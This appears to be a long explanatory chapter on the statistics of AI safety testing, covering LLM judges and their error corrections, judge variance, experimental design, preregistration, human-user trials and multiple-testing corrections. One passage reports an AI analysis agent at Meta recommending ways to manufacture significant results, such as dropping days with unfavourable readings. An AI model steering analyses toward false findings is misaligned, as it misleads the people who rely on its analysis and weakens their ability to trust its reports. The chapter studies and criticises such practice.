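Weak judges add little even when both outcomes are common. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 guess which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, and kept human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the textbook formula. The judge's raw labels gave the worst results, with intervals that never contained the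 true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair.

Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods usually certified more safe systems than their own test did. They defend their test because it shows how the judge errs, which helps testers choose a better judge. In a follow-up, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, try to keep that advantage while estimating the failure rate more accurately. They estimate the failure rate, the TPR and the FPR together, but confine the judge's two rates to plausible ranges from the calibration set. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, and it helped most when human labels were few. The method introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside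 the ranges, which is harder to accept when certifying a system as safe than when estimating its failure rate.

### When the calibration set does not match the test

Prediction-powered inference requires the calibration set to contain the same share of failures as the test. Safety testers often break this condition on purpose, because a random sample contains too few failures to study the judge. Suppose the company's calibration set has 500 leaks and 500 harmless replies. The judge flags 450 of the leaks and 10 of the harmless replies, which gives a rate of 46%, four points below the true 50%. Adding four points to the 2.44% from the large sample gives 6.44%, nearly 13 times the true rate of 0.5%.

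The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.5% here because it uses only the judge's error rates on each kind of reply. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both samples. However, none of the seven judges they examined on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

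The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on the calibration outputs and the test outputs. This assumption can fail when a company measures the judge's error rates on one system's outputs and reuses them for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B marked two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration set for both models could make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, any mismatch in error rates distorts the result more when the judge is weak.

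### Total evaluation error

So far the company has used one judge with one set of instructions. A different judge, or the same judge with reworded instructions, might have flagged a different share of the replies, and the usual error bar leaves this out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined uncertainty total evaluation error. It comes from a mixed model like the one NIST uses for accuracy tests, with judges and prompts added. Without temperature and some of the interactions, the variance of the average score is

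*V*(items)/*N* + *V*(prompts)/*P* + *V*(judges)/*M* + *V*(items × judges)/(*N* × *M*) + *V*(prompts × judges)/(*P* × *M*) + *V*(repeats)/(*N* × *P* × *M* × *R*),

for *N* items, *P* wordings of the prompt, *M* judges and *R* repeats. The term for items × judges covers disagreements over particular items, such as a borderline reply that only one judge considers a leak. The term for judges covers overall strictness.

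Scoring more replies reduces only the error terms that have *N*, the number of replies, in the denominator. Suppose one judge flags 2% of replies, a second 4% and a third 6%. Picking one of them at random gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The usual standard error for a flagged rate of 4% is 0.6 points with 1,000 replies and 0.06 points with 100,000, but the 1.6 points from the choice of judge don't shrink. The larger test therefore gives a narrower interval that is more likely to miss the average of the three judges.

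Messing found this effect in 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers. The target was the average verdict of three judges with five prompts each. With only one judge and one prompt, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval fell to 78% as the sample grew to 2,000 comparisons. Messing warns that such hidden variation can reverse a study's conclusion.

For a safety demonstration, Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, and collected 141 responses from four chatbots. Three judges then scored every response, using several prompt wordings and repeated runs. They rated 94% of the responses safe, and their disagreements were concentrated in the borderline cases. The variance of the average score came from the following sources:

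| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Each remaining source | under 5% |

The three sources that involve judges account for 73% of the variance. When Messing leaves out one judge at a time, that share ranges from 68% to 83%. Across this demonstration and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the full standard errors were about two to three times as large.

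These shares describe Messing's three judges, not the benchmark's own scoring. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that the first version of the benchmark already used several judges together, and that its developers kept the judges' identities secret so that nobody could use them as a filter to get a perfect score. Three judges are also too few to show how much judges in general vary. If they were a random sample from a larger population with normally distributed strictness, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about half to about six times the observed value.

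### What several judges can and cannot fix

Averaging over judges is the obvious remedy. In Messing's projections for the safety test, three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

The company can get much of the benefit without paying for more scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates the judges so that each scores an equal share of the items. If the company gives each of its three judges a third of the replies, in random order, the strict and lenient judges offset one another. Zhu and colleagues tried this with five models that answered general questions and judged one another's answers. With five scores per question, the winner differed from the full panel's choice in 51%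 of repetitions when one randomly chosen judge gave all the scores, and in 20% when the judges took turns. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place by its own scores, but the panel ranked it last.

Rotating judges brings the score closer to what the whole panel would have given. If all the judges share a bias, the panel's average has that bias, and the error bar doesn't reflect it. Messing likewise distinguishes a score's reliability from its correctness, which only human labels or other known answers can establish.

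Shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for clustered test items applies to judges as well, and gives

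9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. A larger panel with the same correlation could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. Judges may do better on clear-cut leaks, but a customer-service agent's leaks can be easy to overlook. Suppose a caller guesses another customer's address and the agent replies, "Yes, that's the one we have." If all three judges check only for addresses in the agent's own words, they will all mark the reply harmless. Adding a fourth judge that checks the same way would shrink the error bar but still miss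 the leak. The company would find it only if people also read a random sample of the replies that no judge flagged.

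## How does the design of an experiment protect its conclusion?

Suppose the company adds a privacy instruction to its customer-service agent at the start of March, and the leak rate falls from 2% in February to 1% in March. With enough requests, the confidence interval for the change will exclude zero, but the instruction may still have had no effect. Perhaps the supplier updated the underlying model that month, or customers asked simpler questions. To learn what caused the fall, the company has to design a comparison that rules out the other explanations.

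### Control conditions and random assignment

The effect of a change is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write this for changes to the way developers train a model as

effect = E[ *y*(*a*) ] − E[ *y*(∅) ],

where *y*(*a*) is the outcome with the change *a*, *y*(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over random variation. For the agent, *y*(∅) is the leak rate in March without the instruction, and February's rate is a poor substitute. A control condition supplies the missing number. If the company runs the old agent alongside the new one in March, a model update or a change in customers affects both and largely drops out of the difference.

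Comparisons of published models usually lack such a control. As König and colleagues point out, newer models reach a given benchmark score with much less computing power than older ones. Better architectures might explain this, but over the same years developers also increasingly chose training data that resembles the benchmark tasks. Calendar time is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the architecture and the score and so makes them correlate.

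A control condition can still mislead if the two versions get different requests. If staff send the simple cases to the new agent, it will look safer. Assigning customers to versions at random prevents such systematic differences, including ones nobody has thought of, and the confidence interval already covers chance imbalances. In a test environment, the company can give every request to both versions. It should still randomise the order of the runs, because if it tests one version on Monday and the other on Friday, a server change on Wednesday will look like an effect of the instruction.

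### One factor at a time, or every combination

Changing only one factor lets the company attribute a difference to that factor, but it can't show how two changes work together. Suppose the company is considering both the privacy instruction and a newer model, and the true leak rates are as follows:

| | No privacy instruction | Privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| New model | 1.5% | 2.5% |

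Each change on its own reduces leaks compared with the old model without the instruction. A company that tested them one at a time would probably launch both, and its leak rate would rise to 2.5%. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, would reveal the problem. It also uses the data well, since every request provides evidence about both factors. But the number of combinations multiplies with each added factor, so five factors with three settings each make 243.

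### Blind scoring, controls and fresh items

Scorers who expect the new version to be safer may judge its replies more favorably. Blind scoring removes this bias by hiding which version wrote each reply. The replies must also contain no clues to their version, such as a phrase that only the new instructions produce. This applies whether the scorers are people or language models.

A positive control is a case in which the test should find something. If the company plants 50 leaks among the replies and the judge flags none, the judge's finding no leaks by the agent is not evidence that the agent doesn't leak. A negative control is a case in which the test should find no difference. Kaplan's comparisons of a model with itself were negative controls, and the models trained on known shares of harmful answers were positive controls.

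Testers also need items that nobody used while building the system. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of the instruction on the same 300 requests, and every version really leaks on 1% of requests. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no leaks, so if the runs are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version shows none. On 300 fresh requests, that version still has a 5% chance of showing no leaks.

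Finally, the company needs a rule for replies that it can't score. If 10 of 1,000 replies leak and another 40 break off mid-sentence, the failure rate is 1% when the incomplete replies count as safe and 5% when they count as failures. Either rule is defensible, so the company should choose one before it sees which gives the better result. For the same reason, it should decide in advance how to count refusals.

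### Six models in four set-ups

A large experiment from 2026 used nearly all of these safeguards, and its problems are as instructive as its results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked whether a model's safety scores still hold when a developer puts it inside a scaffold, a program that wraps the model and may call it several times to answer one question. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, once directly and once with each of three scaffolds:

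- In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls known as workers answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

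The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions. They contain 2,617 items in all, so the full factorial design produced 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 answers. Gringras analysed 60,112 of these after excluding 2,696, mostly because a service had supplied the wrong version of Google's Gemini for the sycophancy items.

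Gringras preregistered the study, which means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, design and analysis plan before collecting the data. The plan included a margin of ±2 percentage points for equivalence tests. A program read the answers to the multiple-choice questions, about 81% of the total. A language model judged the rest after Gringras removed traces of the scaffold and the tested model's identity.

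| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct use (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds made statistically significant changes, but these also pass the equivalence test, so the average difference is real but negligible. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

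These averages hide much larger effects. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test on their own. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by just 0.4 points, but the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell by nearly 17 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while for Llama 4 it rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Someone who used the average to choose a scaffold for Opus would have missed that fall.

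BBQ shows why a benchmark needs control items. Some of its questions are ambiguous, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. For the others, the passage states the answer. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous questions but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others. If the test had included only ambiguous questions, the scaffold would have looked like an improvement.

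### Tracing the drop to missing answer options

Gringras had registered TruthfulQA as a negative control, expecting no scaffold to change its score. With the map-reduce scaffold, the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. The failed prediction raised the possibility that the scaffold had changed the test rather than the model's safety. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the model might lose the answer options when it split up a question.

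To check, Gringras recorded the input to each call for 150 runs of the map-reduce scaffold. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, three of 148 to the second and five of 125 to the third, so the workers were almost always answering open questions. The final call saw the options again, but had to choose among them using the workers' answers.

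The next step was to give the options back to every worker and see whether the scores recovered. Five models answered the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ in each set-up:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
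| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of the models, though the percentages for individual models are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The workers also received a note telling them to consider the options, so the experiment changed two things at once.

Two further comparisons made other explanations less likely. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered scores on the same items by 5.5 to 30 points. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. A larger number of calls doesn't explain it either, because a chain of four calls with neutral instructions changed BBQ scores by less than four points. When the same four calls included aggressive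 instructions to check for bias, every model's score fell, by up to 22 points.

The result also doesn't apply to every program called map-reduce. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a version that shows workers the original question. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, LangChain's version lowered accuracy by four points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version.

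### What the question format changes

Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 questions, using five models.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

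The format can change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best when the questions were multiple-choice, scoring 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% when they were open-ended. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis illustrates the difference between the formats with the capital of Laos. Naming it from memory is harder than picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, and the two tasks provide different evidence of what a person knows.

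This comparison also changed both the answer format and the scoring method. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could have produced part of the gap. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole procedure, not to the format alone. Having people score a sample of both kinds of answer, without knowing which model wrote them, would help separate the effects of format and scoring.

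### Where the study left its plan

Gringras added the sycophancy test late, in a public addendum, because the items in the original plan turned out to be questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism, and did not measure sycophancy. Gringras kept the original items as a negative control. No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on them, but they were not a perfect control. With map-reduce, Opus's score rose by 10.8 points, and across all models 31% of the answers switched between right and wrong, with about as many switching one way as the other.

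Other departures could have affected the results more directly. The plan allowed scaffolded answers up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), but a configuration error limited them to 1,024, the same as direct answers. Cutting answers short could make a scaffold look worse than it is. Of the 625 empty answers that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the output limit. Gringras also added a sixth model, replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one, and ran far fewer alternative analyses than planned. The follow-up with four calls was supposed to use fresh items, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study, so its results are only descriptive.

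An earlier version of the study had also departed from the plan by using keywords instead of a language model to detect refusals. The two methods agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, and Gringras went back to the registered method.

The treatment of unreadable answers also affected the results. Gringras counted them as unsafe but reported figures without them as well. On the multiple-choice items, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 when they were excluded. For Gemini, excluding them changed the effect of ReAct from −1.6 to +0.6 points.

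A more serious weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the experiment's code and was also one of the six models tested. It also served as the second judge on a sample that included some of its own answers. If the code suits Opus's style of answering, it could inflate Opus's score in direct use and so exaggerate its losses under a scaffold. Without Opus, the effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on its scores. However, leaving out Opus's answers doesn't undo the choices it made in the code that tested the other five models. Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the study with a pipeline built by a different model, and has released the code.

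### Preregistration and the record of pilot runs

Readers can examine these departures because Gringras published a plan and listed where the study differed from it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such plans should be standard. Experiments with people are expensive, which limits how often researchers can repeat them in search of a better result, but another version of an experiment with AI agents may take only seconds and cost pennies. The failed versions do not appear in the published paper. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

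Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and the limits on tokens and retries. They also state in advance whether they will exclude refused or malformed answers, try again, or count them as a separate category. If a language model does the scoring, they fix its version and instructions too.

The template also asks researchers to record their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts can be legitimate, because developing a good prompt is part of the work, but readers need to know if the researchers kept the one that gave the expected result. If the company that tried 20 privacy instructions registered a plan only after the last attempt, the plan would look rigorous but omit the reason for the clean result.

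Preregistration doesn't have to stop safety testers from following up a surprising leak, since Vaccaro asks researchers only to label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. Testers need this freedom because they often don't know in advance which failures to look for. One genuine leak proves that leaks are possible, whatever the plan said. A claim about how often the agent leaks, or about which version leaks less, needs more protection, which the tester can get by registering a second test on fresh requests. Gringras's format experiment is a partial example. The idea came from the surprising map-reduce result, so Gringras fixed the design before collecting new data but still called the findings exploratory.

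In a large psychology replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results, which is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting. But researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't, so this evidence is only suggestive. Preregistration also can't fix a bad measure, as Gringras's original sycophancy items show.

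### Trials with human users

Some risks depend on what people can do with an AI system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A suitable control group therefore has access to search engines and textbooks. Unlike a model, a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt, so researchers usually assign each participant at random to work either with or without the AI system.

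*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules for randomised trials in medicine, economics and other fields into 33 guidelines. It emphasises problems that drug trials rarely have. The developer may update the model during the trial, so researchers should fix its version. If teammates might share what the AI told them, researchers should randomise teams instead of individuals. Members of the control group may also secretly use an AI system.

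A dangerous system looks safer than it is when people in the control group secretly use a similar one. Suppose access to a model raises the share of people who complete a harmful task by 10 percentage points. If 20% of the control group use such a model and benefit as much, the measured difference is only 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The trial would then need about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many participants to keep the same power.

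The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%, for new claims about cause and effect. Keeping power at 80% then requires about 70% more participants, and without them power falls to about 50%. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but missing a real increase in danger may be the worse mistake in a safety trial. The guidelines ask researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals, which show how large an increase the trial could have missed.

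The result of even a well-run trial may not hold for a newer model, another task or more experienced users. The measure can also be flawed. If assessors reward fluent writing, access to an AI system may raise participants' scores without making them more capable.

### Reporting standards and actual practice

Readers can judge these safeguards only if the testers describe them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Another Anthropic document, linked to its research grants on wellbeing, recommends comparing automated scorers with human experts and reporting how well they agree, considering a scoring model other than the one under test, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. Reading transcripts can be very effective, as when Gringras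 compared raw answers with their scores and found a programming error that had created a false gap of 48 points.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers should report the number of items and runs, the uncertainty, the exact model version, the active safeguards and the results under other test conditions. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. They can give dangerous details to an independent body instead of publishing them. The checklist assesses only the report, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and meet every requirement.

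*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing public records of benchmarks, test runs and models into one searchable format, so developers don't have to fill in another form. However, the cards can include only what someone has already published. The paper leaves pilot runs and decisions made before a test to preregistration, so even a complete card wouldn't show that a company had tried 20 prompts.

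Practice falls well short of these recommendations. McCaslin and colleagues report that developers often leave out basic details of their methods. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, covering AI testing in general, not only safety. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation. These figures could overstate the gap, because some details may appear in the original reports but not in the shared records.

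Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

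## How often does a safety finding come from chance or from the choice of analysis?

Suppose an update hasn't changed the agent's leak rate for any kind of request, and the company tests for a change in each of 20 kinds, such as refunds and address changes. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference, so the chance that 20 independent tests all find none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The company therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. If it reports only the kind of request that seemed to change, readers will see a p-value of perhaps 3% and won't know about the other 19 tests.

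### Three corrections

Now suppose the company tests the agent on six kinds of personal data, and it seems to leak most of them more often after the update. The table gives each kind's p-value and its adjusted value under three standard corrections. A result is significant if its adjusted value is below 5%.

| Data leaked | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
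| Phone numbers | 0.9% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Payment details | 1.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Order histories | 3.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Complaints | 4.8% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Birth dates | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Five results are significant without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini–Hochberg.

Bonferroni's correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here six. Holm's multiplies the smallest by six, the next smallest by five, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Both keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding among all the tests, at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni's correction is also significant under Holm's, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that it is simpler.

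The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among all findings. With *M* tests and the p-values in rising order, the adjusted value of the *i*-th is

*q*₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of *p*₍ⱼ₎ × *M*/*j* for any *j* ≥ *i*,

as *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, sets it out. The method accepts some false findings in exchange for missing fewer real ones. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of dependence, but not all.

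A correction can remove a result that looks convincing on its own. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested whether asking a chatbot for one style changes another, with 156 tests for each model and type of conversation. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to become less friendly when asked to be professional, with a p-value of 0.25%. Bonferroni's correction for the 156 tests raised the p-value to 39%.

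The strictness of a correction also depends on which tests are grouped together. The same researchers corrected each of their 16 sets of 156 tests separately. Treating all 2,496 tests as one family would have made the threshold 16 times stricter. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Holm's method to eight comparisons but acknowledges choosing the eight after the results were available. The correction doesn't account for other comparisons that the researchers could have highlighted instead.

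### How a correction can hide a real danger

The result for payment details in the table loses its significance under Holm's method only because the company also tested five other kinds of data. Testing for more dangers makes each one harder to confirm. If a test on its own would detect a particular increase in leaks 80% of the time, it would detect that increase 41% of the time as one of 20 tests with Bonferroni's correction, and 25% of the time as one of 100. With 20 tests, raising the detection rate back to 80% takes 90% more requests.

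A false alarm in a search for dangers usually means running a follow-up test, while missing a real danger may allow thousands of leaks. The company can therefore search with a lenient threshold, then test whatever it finds on fresh requests and correct for multiple testing only across those follow-up tests.

The company needs no correction if it launches the agent only after tests show that the leak rate is below the limit for each of the 20 kinds of request. If the leak rate for any kind is at or above the limit, the agent has at most a 5% chance of passing that kind's test, and so at most a 5% chance of launching. But this rule can easily block a safe agent. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing them all.

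### How many leaderboard gaps are real?

Ranking *K* models involves *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 36 for nine models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, each with an adjusted p-value of 6.5%. One of them was between the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

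This result depends on the choice of correction. By the textbook formula, the three gaps have p-values of about 1.7%, 2.5% and 2.9%, so all three would be significant with no correction or with Benjamini–Hochberg. Chandrahas had only the total scores and so had to treat the nine sets of answers as independent. A paired test on the answers to each question would probably have been more sensitive, so three is best read as an upper limit. Most rankings get no such check. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

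### Tests that nobody reports

Corrections for multiple tests account only for the tests that someone counts. Suppose the company measures the effect of a privacy instruction and could use any of five prompts for the judge, three judge models, two rules for unfinished replies and two definitions of a leak. All these choices are defensible, and together they allow 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 analyses. Because the analyses use the same replies, their results are correlated, so the chance of at least one false finding is lower than for 60 independent tests, but it can still be far above 5%. The chance rises even if the company runs only a few of the 60. For example, it might try one analysis, find the result odd and change the rule for unfinished replies, without noticing that it has run a second test.

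Gringras listed 29 analysis choices and used a preregistered plan to limit this freedom in a study of scaffolds. Even two options for each choice would allow more than 500 million analyses. The choice of scorer alone could reverse a result. One effect on DeepSeek V3.2 changed from a 14.2-point fall to a 3.6-point rise when refusals were identified by a language model instead of by keywords. In another analysis, the measured rate of information leakage was 39.3% with the keyword method and 4.4% with the language model.

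With AI agents, running extra analyses takes almost no effort. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse randomised trials of product changes. In some sessions, the agent recommended ways to get a significant result, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. Even if the user checked only four separate weeks, a change with no effect would have a 19% chance of producing a significant result in at least one. Meta now audits the agent's sessions for such searches, and for experiments that users extend after seeing the results.

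### Language models as annotators

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion. They studied social science tasks, but the procedure resembles a safety test with a judge. A language model labels texts, and researchers then test whether two groups of texts differ. The team gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and formed 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They then ran the same significance test on the reference labels, which came mostly from people, and on each set of model labels, and counted an error whenever the two conclusions differed.

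The best models had an error rate of about 31%. This is the average of the error rates for tests where the reference labels showed no effect and tests where they showed one, so it can differ from the share of hypotheses the models got wrong. For GPT-4o, when the reference labels showed no effect, 26.3% of tests found one. When the reference labels showed an effect, 31.7% of tests missed it and 4.3% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The average is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or 31.2%. The smallest models, with about a billion parameters, had an error rate of 50%, hardly better than the 53% from labels assigned at random.

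These errors came from ordinary choices, but someone who wanted a particular answer could produce errors much more often by picking the model and prompt that gave it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, some combination still created a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hid a real one in 68.1%. Some combination also gave the right answer for nearly every hypothesis, so a reader who sees only one result can't tell whether it is correct.

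The error count is strict because it includes cases where the conclusions differ but the evidence is almost the same, such as a p-value of 4% with the reference labels and 6% with the model's labels. Error rates rose to nearly 70% close to the 5% threshold, but they remained substantial far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models made fewer errors, so the rates may be lower for current models.

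On one task, some combinations scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. The reliability of a comparison depends on whether the errors fall equally on both groups, as it does when a judge scores two systems. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement between a judge and people, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

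Human labels helped more. Using only 100 human labels, and no model labels, reduced false findings to about 10%, but a sample that small misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also controlled false findings, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from every combination they tried.

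### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the results of many analyses at once. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice in the analysis and run every combination, each of which is a specification. They plot the estimated effects from lowest to highest, with confidence intervals, above a grid that marks the options used for each estimate. If the lowest estimates all come from the same judge, for example, the reader can see that the finding depends on that judge.

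Gringras ran the analysis in 18 ways, using every combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for handling unreadable answers. The map-reduce scaffold significantly lowered safety scores in all 18 analyses. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15, and ReAct in 12.

A wider, exploratory curve varied nine choices and used five models. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of the 256 specifications that included it. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in about 74% of the specifications, although the main analysis had found a small but significant decline. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would have had no reason to doubt the direction of the effect.

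Agreement across a specification curve is weaker evidence than it looks because the specifications share most of their data. Eighteen significant results are therefore not 18 independent confirmations, and the curve can't reveal a flaw that all of them share. Every map-reduce result on Gringras's shorter curve came from the scaffold that failed to pass the answer options to most of its workers. That curve also did not vary the scoring method, although doing so had changed several of the study's other findings.

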